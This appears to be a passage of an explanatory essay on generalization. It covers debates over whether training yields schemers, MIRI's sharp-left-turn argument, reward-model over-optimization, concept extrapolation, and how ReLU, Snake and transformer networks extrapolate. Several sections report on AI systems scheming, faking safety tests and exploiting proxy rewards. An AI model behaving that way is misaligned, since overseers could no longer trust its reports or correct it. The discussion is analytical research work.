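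Simplicity is the obvious candidate for what training favours, but Carlsmith worries that it might favour schemers, since a schemer can have a very simple goal. He gives more weight to the extra reasoning that scheming requires, which counts against it. He also accepts that good evidence about what training favours would make counting arguments much less important. This seems right, but Belrose and Pope then need to show more than their comparison with overfitting can establish. The comparison defeats an argument that counts all functions equally, whereas the hazy counting argument rests only on our not knowing what training favours.

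In the comments on Belrose and Pope's essay, Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, argues that counting and simplicity arguments are equivalent if the counting is done properly. A short specification leaves the rest of a program free to vary, so many programs implement it. "Pursue some goal or other" is shorter than "pursue helpfulness", and if the goal is then picked at random, it will probably be a bad one. Byrnes adds that a sufficiently capable system with almost any goal could give correct answers in training as part of a scheme, so training would not eliminate those goals. This assumes the system can plan such a deception, and he agrees that counting gives negligible evidence of danger if it can't. Davis replies that he had been assuming networks favour functions that are quick to compute as well as short to describe. Deception takes more computation than honesty, because the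 system has to keep track of both the truth and its story.

Davis had a related exchange with writers at MIRI about "Deadly By Default", an essay that explains the institute's position to a general audience. The essay represents the training data as a teal shape and the resulting AI as a black one, and argues that many different black shapes would pass the same test. Davis objected that this treats very complicated shapes as no less likely than simple ones. He thought the difficulty is that developers do not know which training data would make the behaviour they want the simplest fit. The essay's author agreed that the bias towards simplicity is real and a reason for marginal hope, but thought it too weak to solve the problem, and placed the burden of proof on anyone who claims to know how to choose the right data. Another MIRI writer added that a function that is simple for a network could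 still look strange to people. Davis accepted that this happens and gave the example of image classifiers, which often rely on patterns that predict the label but seem counterintuitive to people.

By the end they disagreed more about why training could produce the wrong goal than about whether it could. The reason matters in practice because better data will not help much if the outcome is close to random. If training instead finds the simplest function that fits the data, developers can change the outcome by changing the data, provided they can work out which functions are simple for the network.

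### Evidence that could decide between the views

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), criticize Yudkowsky and Soares for a theory of future AI that makes no testable predictions about present systems. They point out that listing endless sinister motives for a colleague who brings cookies to the office doesn't make any of them plausible. Their demand for testable predictions applies equally to the simplicity view. Whatever goal an agent turns out to have, someone can call it the simplest one afterwards. The view makes a prediction only if researchers decide how to measure simplicity before they look at the agent's behaviour.

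One test is to repeat the same training from different random starts. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* suggests that an AI's preferences might come out differently each time, but Davis expects much more regular results. He cites Draxler and colleagues, who found in 2018 that continuous paths of low loss connect the results of separate training runs. But low loss along a path shows only that the networks on it fit the training data. Mingard and colleagues' 1,000 runs all fitted the training half of the inputs perfectly and still produced many different functions. To test goals this way, researchers have to compare the trained networks in situations where the candidate goals require different actions. If nearly every run produces a goal that was identified in advance as simple, that favours the simplicity view over the view that training doesn't determine the goal.

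Another test is to include a few counterexamples to the proxy in the training data. An agent could then learn the intended goal, or it could keep the proxy and memorize the exceptions. There are vastly more ways to memorize exceptions, but doing so makes the rule more complicated. Langosco and colleagues trained a video-game agent that learned to go for a coin once they moved the coin in a couple of percent of training levels. Davis therefore counts this result as evidence that networks prefer simple functions.

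Neither test shows whether simplicity favours the goal the developers want. To test this, researchers could keep the two goals equally rewarded in every training maze but change how easily the agent can detect each one, for example by giving the doors a conspicuous shape and a faint colour. If networks learn whichever goal is simpler for them, agents that used to go to red things should start going to doors.

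## The view that goals do not extend the way functions do

The first two views disagree about which goal training produces, but both assume that a learned goal extends to new situations much as a fitted curve extends past its data. Some researchers doubt this assumption for largely independent reasons, so a good reply to one reason does not answer the others.

### Mistakes about the world correct themselves

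Imagine that an agent leaves the red-door mazes wrongly expecting every door to open inwards, and heading for red things instead of doors. In a new maze, a red bucket stands behind a blue door that opens outwards. The agent pushes the door, but it doesn't open. If the agent can learn from experience, it will soon try pulling, because a false belief about doors gets in the way of almost any plan. It then walks through the doorway and stops at the bucket. It has reached its goal, so nothing in the maze gives it a reason to change that goal.

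Yudkowsky made the general argument in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, his 2022 list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. He wrote that "reality hits back" at wrong beliefs, but not at a goal that fits the training cases and goes wrong elsewhere. In *A central AI alignment problem*, Soares argues that many different kinds of training lead to good reasoning, because very different tasks teach the same lessons about thinking accurately and planning. Those lessons leave open what the system uses its skills for, and he sees no similar tendency for training to lead to the goals the developers want. Soares expects a "sharp left turn", when a system's skills start to work far outside its training but its good behaviour does not carry over.

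If this is right, simplicity bias helps abilities more than goals. The world follows fairly simple rules, so a network biased toward the simplest fit to its observations has a good chance of finding rules that hold elsewhere. But the simplest fit to people's ratings may be something nobody wanted, because, as *AGI Ruin* points out, it would reproduce the raters' systematic errors. Careless training also does more harm to goals than to skills. If developers accidentally make the mazes too hard, the agent still learns to find its way around, but if they accidentally reward it for touching red paint, they change what it pursues.

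Soares's main evidence is human evolution, in which our abilities carried over to a new environment but the aim of reproducing didn't. Our ancestors had no rockets to practise on, yet their descendants reached the Moon.

Quintin Pope, who with Belrose wrote the reply to counting arguments, thinks the analogy with evolution compares the wrong things. Natural selection shaped the genome, which sets up how a newborn learns and what its brain finds rewarding. Each person then learns in their own surroundings, rather than inheriting a brain already trained in the ancestral world. On this account, a hunter-gatherer and an office worker resemble two agents trained separately with the same reward function in different environments. It is unsurprising that a reward for sweet food produces a liking for ice cream where ice cream is available. Selection also had no practical way to reward people for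 having descendants, who arrive too late and too rarely for such a reward to teach much, so it rewarded things that tended to lead to descendants, such as sex. AI developers can reward outcomes more directly and correct a system as it learns.

These differences make evolution poor evidence for how often training will go wrong. They weaken the argument about correction less, because that argument does not depend on evolution. Developers also reward proxies, such as a rater's approval, when the outcome they care about is hard to measure.

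The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues for the opposite conclusion in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024). He starts from a passing remark in a paper on language models that a reward model, a network trained to predict how people would rate an output, usually generalizes better than the policy that learns from it. Millidge notes that a reward model is often just a small layer on top of a much larger network, and works well even though developers have never put much effort into it. He argues that judging is generally easier than producing, just as checking a proof is easier than finding one. Young children know what they want in new situations long before they can bring it about. People also write about their values constantly, so a network that learns from human text learns those values with almost no extra training. Finally, a system that is unsure whether something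 is good can assume that it is bad and usually do fine, but uncertainty about how to act has no such simple fix.

Most of these arguments concern judgement, and Soares is talking about motivation. He is not reassured that language models answer moral questions as well as they answer other questions, since a system can know what people want without wanting it. People now understand reproductive fitness and still don't organize their lives around it. Both sides could be right, because a network might have a model of human values that generalizes further than any of its skills and still act on something else. The disagreement depends on whether training connects the judgement to the behaviour, which experiments on language models can examine. One common way to connect them is to train the policy to score highly on a reward model. The reward model is then the function that has to extrapolate,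 and the policy determines its inputs.

### An agent chooses its own inputs

Someone testing a fitted curve chooses the test points, but an agent's own actions help determine which situations it meets. The agent steers towards situations it values highly.

Suppose an agent has to choose a number x, and the true value of its choice is 4x − x². This rises to a maximum of 4 at x = 2, falls back to zero at x = 4 and is negative from there on. The agent has learned the value perfectly on [0, 1.5]. Past that boundary it continues in a straight line, as a ReLU network eventually would. The true curve has height 3.75 and slope 4 − 2 × 1.5 = 1 at the boundary, so the learned value beyond it is

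3.75 + (x − 1.5) = x + 2.25

The learned value never stops rising, so the agent always takes the largest x it can get.

| Largest x available | Learned value there | True value there |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| 2 | 4.25 | 4 |
| 3 | 5.25 | 3 |
| 4 | 6.25 | 0 |
| 10 | 12.25 | −60 |

A little freedom helps, because the straight line points towards the true maximum at first, but more freedom leads to a very bad result. Past the boundary the error is (x − 1.5)². If x were drawn at random between 0 and 10, the average error would be about 20, but at the point the agent chooses it is 72. The agent ends up with a large error without looking for one, because it chooses the x with the highest learned value, and far from the data the learned value is high largely because it is wrong. The result depends on how the learned curve continues. If it levelled off at 3.75, the agent would gain nothing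 by leaving the training range, which is one reason to care whether networks revert to a constant far from their data.

In 2023 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this effect in language models. Asking people to rate every output would have cost too much, so they let one fixed reward model, the "gold" model, stand in for human raters and trained other reward models, the proxies, on its judgements. They then optimized a language model against a proxy and checked the results with the gold model. To measure how far the language model had moved from its starting point, they used the KL divergence K, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. As *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) summarizes the result, the gold score first rises in proportion to √K and then declines. Writing d for √K, Gao and colleagues fitted the gold score with

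d(α − βd)

when they generated many answers and kept the one that the proxy liked best, and with

d(α − β log d)

when they used reinforcement learning. The constants α and β depend on the proxy. With α = 4 and β = 1, the first formula is 4d − d², the curve from the example, with distance from the original model in place of x. In general that curve peaks at d = α/2β and is back at its starting height at twice that distance, which means four times the KL divergence. The proxy's own score gives no warning, since it keeps improving.

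*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* reports that Rafailov and colleagues (2024) saw the same rise and fall in methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) collects evidence that larger proxies led to higher gold scores and that, under direct training, a model with 6.9 billion parameters over-optimized less than one with 1 billion. The size of the policy made little difference in Gao and colleagues' experiments, but they tried only two sizes. In other settings with badly specified rewards, more capable agents often scored higher on the specified reward and lower on the true one. A plausible reading is that scale helps when it improves the reward signal but can hurt when it improves only the agent trained on that signal.

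Developers can go back to people for more labels. The agent's choices show where the learned value needs checking, and a single label at x = 10 would expose the error in the example. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that retraining reward models on fresh human feedback slows over-optimization, but that each round helps less than the one before. Collecting labels this way also works only if everyone survives the agent's choice of x = 10. *AGI Ruin* argues that developers can't train a system by letting it take lethal actions and marking them as mistakes.

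Smaller steps reduce that danger. The essay *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* argues that alignment methods for GPT-3 never had to work on GPT-5.4, because developers only need to handle the shift from each model to the next. In the example, an agent could move half a unit at a time and check the true value after each move. It would go from 1.5 to 2 and find a value of 4, then try 2.5, find 3.75 and turn back, having lost only 0.25. This works because the true value changes gradually. A commenter on the essay objects that danger may appear suddenly. Several models in a row could look harmless until a slightly more capable one is able to fake its safety tests. Checking also requires someone who can tell what the true value is, which nobody can do for Christiano's ungradable questions.

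Millidge concedes that a policy can find a reward model's flaws if it optimizes against the model directly, especially if the policy is the more powerful of the two and nothing restrains it. His advice to treat uncertain things as bad is one such restraint. Suppose the agent subtracts a penalty of c(x − 1.5)² for going beyond the boundary. It will then choose x = 1.5 + 1/(2c). If c is 1, it chooses exactly 2, the best possible choice, but if c is 0.1, it chooses 6.5, where the true value is about −16. Caution can therefore work very well, but the examples from [0, 1.5] are equally consistent with every value of c, so the developers can't use them to determine how cautious the agent needs to be.

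The example shows that the average error on test points, which is usually reported in experiments with curves, is the wrong measure to apply to an agent. The error at the points with the highest learned values is much more relevant. None of this shows that learned goals are unlike functions, because the example is itself a function.

### Images and text have no obvious boundary

As with the numbered images, the range that a million photographs cover depends on how one describes them. Even with the obvious description, pixel by pixel, it is unclear what would count as outside that range. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Randall Balestriero, Jérôme Pesenti and Yann LeCun, 2021) uses a standard definition, in which a new input counts as interpolation if it lies in the convex hull of the training inputs, the set of all their weighted averages. On a line, the hull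 is the interval between the smallest and largest inputs, and in a plane it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them.

Balestriero and colleagues argue that once inputs have more than about a hundred dimensions, a new one almost never falls inside the convex hull of the training data, because the number of examples needed to make that likely grows exponentially with the dimension. For example, take 1,000 training points and one new point, all drawn at random from the same source, with independent coordinates. On any one coordinate, the new point is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,001 values and is outside the training range only if it comes first or last, so its probability of being inside is 999/1,001, or 99.8 percent. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, and the probability of being inside the range on all of them is 0.998 to the power of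 3,072, or about 0.2 percent. The probability of being inside the convex hull is even lower, because the hull fills only part of the region those ranges define. Real pixels are not independent, since neighbouring ones tend to be alike, but Balestriero and colleagues found that new images from standard collections also fell outside the hull.

If every new photograph is an extrapolation, it is hard to see what experiments on curves beyond [−π, π] could teach us about images in particular. One reply is that the hull of the training inputs is a poor definition of their range. If we describe x by the pair (sin x, cos x), every input lies on a circle. A new point midway between two training points one degree apart is still outside the hull, because the hull's edge is a straight line that cuts inside the arc, but hardly anyone would call that extrapolation. In a 2022 reply, Laurent Bonnasse-Gahot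 found that activity in the last hidden layer of trained networks varied along only a few dimensions, and that in this compressed description most test inputs did lie within the hull of the training inputs.

One can also accept the definition and deny that it matters. Image classifiers do well on new photographs from the source they were trained on and often badly on those from elsewhere. If both kinds are outside the hull, the hull does not separate success from failure. Balestriero and colleagues themselves conclude that being inside or outside it is a poor indicator of how well a network generalizes.

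A more useful boundary is the point where features that always occurred together in training stop doing so. The alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong gives an example in AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022). Each training image has one handwritten digit above another, either two zeros with the label "zero" or two ones with the label "one". A person sees two features that could decide the label, the top digit and the bottom digit, but there are hundreds, because every small piece of every curve also predicts it. Unlabelled images can narrow these down. If many of them show a zero above a one, the two digits are the features that vary separately, and developers know to ask people about them.

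This helps only if something detects that the new images are different. *Value generalisation 2* treats that as a separate skill, which ordinary classifiers lack. A classifier that has learned to look for snow, the danger in Barnes's husky example, will mislabel new photographs without any sign that they are unfamiliar. With text, the description itself can make an unusual case look familiar. Armstrong told Anthropic's model Claude 5 Fable about a dispute over whether a certain "fellow", who was small, pale and a bit stupid, counted as human. The model agreed with the person who said yes. It identified the allusion to Diogenes, who brought Plato a plucked chicken to mock his definition of man, but did not raise the possibility that the fellow was the chicken. The example illustrates the problem, but one deliberately misleading prompt is weak evidence about models in general.

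The missing boundary is a problem for pessimists too. *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* objects that Yudkowsky's argument relies heavily on undefined phrases such as "far out-of-distribution". Without a definition, any success can be dismissed as not far enough from the training distribution. The comparison with curves is stronger where researchers know which feature they changed, as with a maze that differs from the training mazes only in the colour of its doors.

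### A value may have no single correct continuation

There may be no agreement about how to extend a value to new cases, whereas everyone who knows what a sine is agrees that sin 3π is zero. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) defines its title term as taking a concept, feature or goal from the context that defined it and extending it safely to a more general one. This is needed because of what the paper calls model splintering, in which the features behind a concept shift as the world changes. On AXRP, Armstrong, a co-author, described a system whose reward depends on images of faces. Every smiling face has the word "happy" written on it and every other face has the word "sad". Later the system gains the ability to change the words. The reward could then extend to either smiles or captions, because the system never had to distinguish them in training.

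Here nearly everyone would choose the smiles. Armstrong argues that some concepts have one natural extension to new cases and others have several. A car in a new colour is still a car, and relativity has one clear successor to the older concept of energy. The everyday idea of temperature has two successors, the quantity that physicists define and the sensation of feeling hot or cold. Values can be harder still to extend, because Armstrong does not think there is a "true essence of human value" to find. People formed their preferences piecemeal, in particular circumstances, and those preferences contradict one another when anyone tries to systematize them. The principle of equal rights for all humans has been fairly easy to extend, partly because the line between humans and other animals is so clear. It would be harder to apply if large numbers of Neanderthals were still alive.

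Scientists can also drop a concept that has stopped being useful, as physicists did with the ether. An AI tasked with preventing human suffering must not drop "human" or "suffering", even if it comes to describe the world entirely in terms of atoms. Armstrong argues in *Value generalisation Theory of Change* that human values have no formal definition that covers all possible futures, and that an optimizing AI will search for borderline cases of its goals where it can score highly without producing what anyone wanted. The agent that picks x = 10 does this. Such cases are rare in ordinary life, but they might not stay rare if a powerful system kept looking for them.

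He still thinks people can extend values well enough. One of his favourite examples is the path from "all men are created equal" to votes for women, which goes against the sentence's original intent but follows from it fairly directly. Where several extensions remain plausible, he suggests mixing them with diminishing returns, for instance by adding up their logarithms. Suppose a system has ten units of effort to divide between liberty, which gets a, and freedom from pain, which gets b. If it maximizes 1.1a + b, it spends all ten on liberty because of a small difference in weight that may well be a mistake. If it maximizes 1.1 log a + log b, it spends about 5.2 on liberty and 4.8 on freedom from pain, so getting the weights slightly wrong does little harm.

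AXRP's host, Daniel Filan, objected that two extensions of a goal can be exact opposites. He might always want a high bank balance, or he might want a high one until the Bitcoin blockchain reaches a certain length and a low one after that. No mixture satisfies both. Armstrong agreed that mixing fails for opposed values and called mixing a placeholder for a better method. He would also ignore the second extension unless something in Filan's behaviour suggested a reversal. This is a preference for simple continuations, much like our reason for dismissing a curve that follows the sine through every measured point and then shoots off, but here a person applies it, using human judgement about what is relevant.

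The contrast with the sine is also smaller than it first appears. Zero is the right answer at 3π only because the sine produced the examples. If the Taylor polynomial had produced them, the right answer would be about 796. People produce the examples of values, and developers can ask them about new cases. Their answers will depend on the question's wording and what it leaves out, and Armstrong doubts that anyone can define "informed" or "uncoerced" for every possible situation. But he also thinks that some ways of extending a value are clearly better than others and that a great many are terrible. Soares thinks that aiming an AI at anything at all is harder than deciding where to aim it, and he would leave that decision to some process for working out what people value.

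People who disagree about what liberty would mean for a Neanderthal can still agree that an agent trained to reach doors should not stop at a red bucket. Researchers can therefore score learned goals much as they score curves, as long as they pick situations where people agree on the right behaviour. But a system that passes all such tests could still extend a contested value in a way that half of humanity would reject.

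## What decides a network's predictions of curves and waves beyond its data

A ReLU network small enough to work out by hand shows how a fitted curve goes wrong past its last training point. Suppose the target function is x² and the training examples are x = 0, 1 and 2, with correct values 0, 1 and 4. The function

f(x) = x + 2·max(0, x − 1)

matches all three. Three units are enough to build it, two for x and one for the bend. The function rises with slope 1 until x = 1 and with slope 3 from there on. At x = 10 it gives 28, while x² is 100.

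More data from the same interval would barely help. With thousands of examples between 0 and 2 and plenty of units, the network could follow the parabola closely and leave the interval with a slope of about 4, the parabola's slope at x = 2. It would then predict about 36 at x = 10. To reach the correct value of 100, it would need further bends between 2 and 10, where it has no examples to learn them from.

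Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, measured how extra data inside the training range affects a network's error there. They fitted x² on [−3, 3] with ReLU networks of twelve units, each of which can add at most one bend. Going from 5 training points to 150 cut the error from 0.399 to 0.052, but the number of bends in use only rose from 10 to 12. Most of the improvement came from putting the bends in better places.

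In 1992, Etienne Barnard and L. F. A. Wessels, and separately Pamela Haley and Donald Soloway, found that simple networks extrapolate badly when they learn polynomials. Xu and colleagues start from those tests and work out the general pattern behind the results.

### How quickly the curve straightens

A ReLU network's curve ends up straight, but its last bend could come just past the data or a million units away. Xu and colleagues' first theorem gives a rate. It applies to a network with one hidden layer, in the same limit as the kernel approximation (a very wide network trained with very small steps). Pick any direction v from the origin and move a distance t along it. The average slope over a further step of length h is

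[f((t + h)v) − f(tv)] / h

As t grows, this slope approaches a constant that depends on the training data and the direction. The difference between the slope and that constant shrinks at least as fast as 1/t, so its upper bound is a tenth as large at ten times the distance.

The proof treats each unit as a switch. In this limit, training amounts to finding the smallest weights that make a sum of fixed features match the data. Each feature is a linear function multiplied by a switch, which is on or off depending on which side of a unit's bend the input is on. As long as no switch flips, the sum is a straight line. With a single input x, a unit with weight w and bias b flips at x = −b/w, so it flips far from the origin only if w is very small compared with b. If w and b both come from the same bell curve, about 3.2 percent of units flip beyond x = 10 and 0.32 percent beyond x = 100. The share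 of units that can still bend the curve beyond x = t therefore falls like 1/t.

Real networks are not infinitely wide, so Xu and colleagues also measured how straight the predictions of trained networks were. They trained networks on more than 2,000 combinations of datasets and settings. For each network, they fitted straight lines to its predictions along 5,000 random directions, starting at the edge of the training region and moving outwards. More than 96 percent of the fits had an R², the share of the variation in the predictions that the line accounts for, above 0.99. A parabola would have an R² of about 0.96 if the predictions ran from the edge of the data to eleven times as far from the origin, so 0.99 is a fairly demanding threshold. Along most directions, the predictions became straight immediately outside the training region.

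This explains which functions a ReLU network fails to extrapolate. Xu and colleagues trained networks on inputs within 0.5 or 1 of the origin and tested them as far out as 10. The networks failed on quadratic functions, which grow faster than any straight line, on cosines, which oscillate, and on square roots, which keep flattening. With suitable settings, they succeeded on |x₁| + |x₂| + …, the sum of the inputs' absolute values, which has corners but is straight along every line leading away from the origin.

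### When a straight continuation is the right one

A network whose predictions straighten out beyond its training data can get even a straight-line target wrong, depending on what that data covers. Suppose the target is y = x and every training input is positive. The function max(0, x) fits the data perfectly but gives 0 at x = −3, where the right answer is −3.

In their second theorem, Xu and colleagues prove that if the target is linear and the training inputs cover every direction from the origin, the network's predictions converge to the target everywhere as the number of examples grows. The inputs don't have to extend far in any direction. For an infinitely wide network and a target with d inputs, 2d examples are enough if they consist of a point and its mirror image along each of d perpendicular directions. For y = x, one example with positive x and one with negative x are enough.

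The experiments agreed with the theorem. When the training inputs covered all directions, the error outside the training range was small. It was much larger when Xu and colleagues fixed one input at 0.1 or restricted some inputs to positive values. Linear regression needs less varied data, because d linearly independent examples determine a linear function of d inputs with no constant term. A network can also represent functions that bend, so its training data have to rule those out.

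Xu and colleagues suggest that this is one reason accidental correlations hurt generalization. If every camel in a collection of images stands in a desert, the collection has no camels on grass, so it lacks some directions in the space of possible images. The same is true of Barnes's huskies on snow. In both cases the training data may include many kinds of animals and backgrounds, but not every combination of them.

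Rocha and colleagues distinguish two conditions for a piecewise-linear network to extrapolate correctly. The network must be able to represent the target function exactly, and the training data must single out that function from the others the network can represent. A ReLU network trained on an interval containing the corner of |x| meets both conditions and extrapolates with almost no error. A network trained on three teeth of a fifty-tooth sawtooth could represent all fifty, but it fails the second condition because the data don't determine where the other forty-seven are.

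### Changing the activation function

ReLU produces the straight lines, so an obvious remedy is to use a different activation function. Ziyin, Hartwig and Ueda (2020), in *Neural Networks Fail to Learn Periodic Functions and How to Fix It*, compared activation functions using networks with one hidden layer of 512 units. The training data lay in [−5, 5] with a gap from −1 to 1, to test both interpolation and extrapolation. The targets were x, tanh x, sin x and x², and they repeated each run 21 times. Outside the data, the ReLU networks' predictions went to plus or minus infinity and the tanh networks' predictions levelled off, whichever target they were learning. Ziyin and colleagues also proved that ReLU and tanh networks of any fixed depth eventually behave this way, so neither can continue a wave forever.

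A network's behaviour beyond its data can differ from that of its individual units. Many language models use an activation function called GELU, which is close to zero for large negative inputs and close to a straight line for large positive ones, so a single unit flattens on one side and keeps rising on the other. Rocha and colleagues found that GELU networks trained on x² usually keep rising on both sides. In a network of 64 units trained on [−3, 3], 34 units had positive input weights and kept the curve rising to the right, while the other 30 had negative weights and kept it rising to the left. At x = 200 the network gave about 1,100, while x² is 40,000. Of the fifteen networks they trained at various widths, fourteen rose on both sides. The exception ended up with only positive input weights and flattened on the left.

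An activation function that resembles the target can help a network extrapolate. Xu and colleagues found that networks with the activation z² extrapolated quadratic targets well if they had two layers, since a sum of squares is quadratic. Four-layer networks with the same activation failed because squaring repeatedly produces powers as high as the eighth, which let them fit the same data with many wrong functions.

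For waves, the natural choice would be to use the sine itself. Ziyin and colleagues explain that this makes training difficult. Shifting a unit's input by 2π leaves its output unchanged, so there are endless equivalent settings with bad ones in between, and gradient descent gets stuck. They propose a function called Snake instead:

Snake(z) = z + (1/a)·sin²(az)

The adjustable number a sets how fast it ripples. Its slope is 1 + sin(2az), which is never negative, so the function never turns back on itself as a sine does. A network can still make a pure wave out of it. Adding two units with opposite inputs gives

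Snake(z) + Snake(−z) = (2/a)·sin²(az)

because the straight parts cancel. Trained on a sine with a = 10, a Snake network continued the wave at the right frequency, though with slightly the wrong height. It also did about as well as ReLU networks at classifying images, so gaining the ability to continue waves did not cost much elsewhere.

Ziyin and colleagues prove that a wide enough Snake network can approximate any well-behaved periodic function along the whole number line. The theorem guarantees that suitable parameters exist, but not that training on a short interval will find them. Ziyin and colleagues recommend values of a between about 0.2 and 0.56 for ordinary tasks, and between 5 and 50 when the data are expected to repeat, which suggests that some knowledge of the target helps.

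Designers can also build the right operation into the network. To find the shortest route to a place on a map, you can add each neighbouring place's distance from the start to the length of the road leading from it, and take the smallest total. Xu and colleagues gave a graph neural network, which passes messages between connected points, a built-in step that takes the minimum. The trained parts then only had to learn the addition, which is linear. After training on maps with 20 to 40 points, this network did better on maps with 50 to 70 points than one that added its messages. Within the training range, the two networks differed much less.

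### The same training error with two different inputs

Aguilar and colleagues give the clearest demonstration that training error does not determine extrapolation, because they changed only how the input was represented. They trained networks with five hidden layers of 256 tanh units on the sine over [−π, π] and tested them on [π, 3π]. Some networks received x and others received the pair (sin x, cos x), a transformation of the input called a feature map. The errors below are average errors as a percentage of the sine's average size, so always answering zero would score 100 percent.

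| Input | Error inside the training range | Error outside it |
|---|---|---|
| x | 0.3% | 155.9% |
| (sin x, cos x) | 0.3% | 0.3% |

The network given x did worse than always answering zero. Aguilar and colleagues then trained the same kind of network on data from the ninth-degree Taylor polynomial instead of the sine. Outside the training range, its error was 154.3 percent against the sine and 100.5 percent against the polynomial. A network trained on the sine had errors of 155.9 and 100.6 percent. So the two datasets led to nearly the same continuation, which matched neither function.

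When the network receives sin x and cos x as inputs, every test point lies on a part of the unit circle that the training data covered, so the network no longer has to extrapolate beyond the inputs it was trained on.

Aguilar and colleagues tested a case where the feature map cannot fold new inputs back onto old ones. They used two functions, x² and 4^(x−1), that both equal 1 at x = 1 and 4 at x = 2. The functions stay close between those points, with values of 2.25 and 2 at x = 1.5, but by x = 10 they reach 100 and 262,144. They trained on noisy data from [1, 2] and tested on [2, 10]. x² is a straight line on a plot with logarithms on both axes, and 4^(x−1) is a straight line on a plot with a logarithm on the vertical axis only. They fitted both kinds of straight line to data from each function, and also trained a neural network on the raw numbers.

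| Data came from | Method | Error against x² | Error against 4^(x−1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| x² | Line in log x and log y | 3.2% | 99.8% |
| x² | Line in x and log y | over 9,999% | 13.5% |
| x² | Network on raw numbers | 85.1% | 100.0% |
| 4^(x−1) | Line in log x and log y | 5.6% | 99.8% |
| 4^(x−1) | Line in x and log y | over 9,999% | 12.8% |
| 4^(x−1) | Network on raw numbers | 88.3% | 100.0% |

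Each method extrapolated in its own way regardless of which function had produced the data. Fitting a line to log y against log x gave roughly x² even for data from the exponential, and fitting a line to log y against x gave roughly the exponential even for data from x². The right form did fit the training range better, with an error of about 1 percent compared with about 3 percent for the wrong one. But an error of 3 percent looks like a good fit to anyone who hasn't tried the alternative.

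A neural network given the logarithms did almost as badly as one given the raw numbers, with an error of 83.3 percent on x². The relationship had become a straight line, but the network didn't continue it as one. The logarithm of x ran from 0 to 0.69 in training and up to 2.30 in testing, so the network still had to extrapolate, unlike on the circle. A good description of the input helps only if it brings new inputs within the training range or the model extrapolates correctly from it.

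The same pattern appears in astronomical data. By Kepler's third law, the time a planet takes to orbit its star grows as the 1.5th power of its distance and shrinks as the square root of the star's mass. Aguilar and colleagues trained models on 1,881 known planets close to their stars and tested them on 481 more distant ones. A linear fit to the logarithms of the measurements recovered exponents of 1.493 and −0.493, with an error of 3.8 percent on the distant planets. A neural network's error was 79.0 percent when given the raw measurements and 60.9 percent when given their logarithms.

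How the input is described also matters for images. Aguilar and colleagues trained an image classifier from scratch to recognize tumours in tissue slides from three hospitals. They then tested it on slides from another hospital that stains its samples differently. Its score was the chance that it rated a random tumour image above a random normal one, so guessing would score 50 percent. The classifier scored about 99.8 percent on the training hospitals and 75.4 percent on the new one. When they first converted all slides to a common set of stain colours, using a physical model of how dyes absorb light, the score on the new hospital rose to 98.4 percent. Converting the colours at random instead lowered it to 63.1 percent.

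### Digits, and combinations missing from the training data

A feature map can improve extrapolation without containing the answer. In *Extrapolation of Periodic Functions Using Binary Encoding of Continuous Numerical Values*, Powell, Caraballo-Vega and colleagues (2025) rescaled their inputs to between 0 and 1 and wrote them in binary. For example, 0.75 is one half plus one quarter, or 0.11 in binary, so the network receives the digits 1, 1, followed by zeros. They trained an ordinary network on inputs below 0.7 and tested it between 0.7 and 1, using sine, triangle, sawtooth and square waves.

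For comparison, the same network received a fixed set of sines and cosines of x, with frequencies 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, instead of the binary digits of x. Both inputs worked well when the target wave went through 24 cycles between 0 and 1. At about 22.6 cycles, the sines and cosines failed on all four waves, while the binary digits still worked, though unreliably on the triangle wave. At 17 cycles, both did worse and their results varied a lot from run to run. A network that received x itself could not even fit the training data.

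Powell and colleagues do not offer a mechanism, but the case of 24 cycles has a simple partial explanation. Changing the first binary digit moves x by one half, which is exactly 12 cycles, and changing the second moves it by one quarter, which is exactly 6. The wave has the same value after either change, so a network can ignore both digits. This helps with inputs from 0.75 up, which all start with the digits 1, 1. No input below 0.7 does, so the training data included both values of each digit but never this combination. The explanation does not cover the success at 22.6 cycles, where both digits affect the answer. The method also cannot continue the wave past the end of the rescaled range, because binary digits after the point can only represent numbers below 1.

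Writing numbers as digits is not enough to make a network continue a wave correctly beyond its data. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transformers Have the Ability for Periodicity Generalization?*, trained a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, on sin x with x written as a string such as +3.1415926. Both this transformer and a variant with a module designed for periodic patterns learned the sine on [−3π, 3π] but failed outside that range. The repetition is hard to see in this format because adding 2π to a number changes nearly all of its decimal digits in no obvious pattern. Numbers from 10 upward also have more digits before the decimal point than any training input.

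Liu and colleagues' main experiment uses Coper, a benchmark they built to test whether networks can combine repeating patterns. Each problem has two repeating sequences of digits, and the network has to add them position by position, keeping only the last digit of each sum. If one sequence repeats 1, 2, 3 and the other repeats 1, 2, the answer repeats 2, 4, 4, 3, 3, 5. The training sequences had repeat lengths from 4 to 14, but the researchers left out every pair in which both lengths were between 8 and 11. They tested the transformer on three kinds of problem.

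| Repeat lengths in the test | Digits correct |
|---|---|
| Pairs seen in training | 94.7% |
| Pairs left out of training, both lengths from 8 to 11 | 29.8% |
| Pairs with a length outside 4 to 14 | 22.6% |

The network was trained on many sequences of length 9 and many of length 10, but never on the two together. It did almost as badly on these pairs as on lengths beyond the training range, so falling between the smallest and largest training examples did little to prevent errors.

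When Liu and colleagues used a narrower range of lengths and filled in most of the gap, leaving out only two pairs, accuracy on the missing pairs rose to 56.5 percent, but accuracy beyond the range stayed at 22.7 percent. Increasing the network's depth from three layers to seven raised accuracy on the missing pairs from 29.8 to 57.2 percent, and accuracy beyond the range from 22.6 to 32.7 percent.

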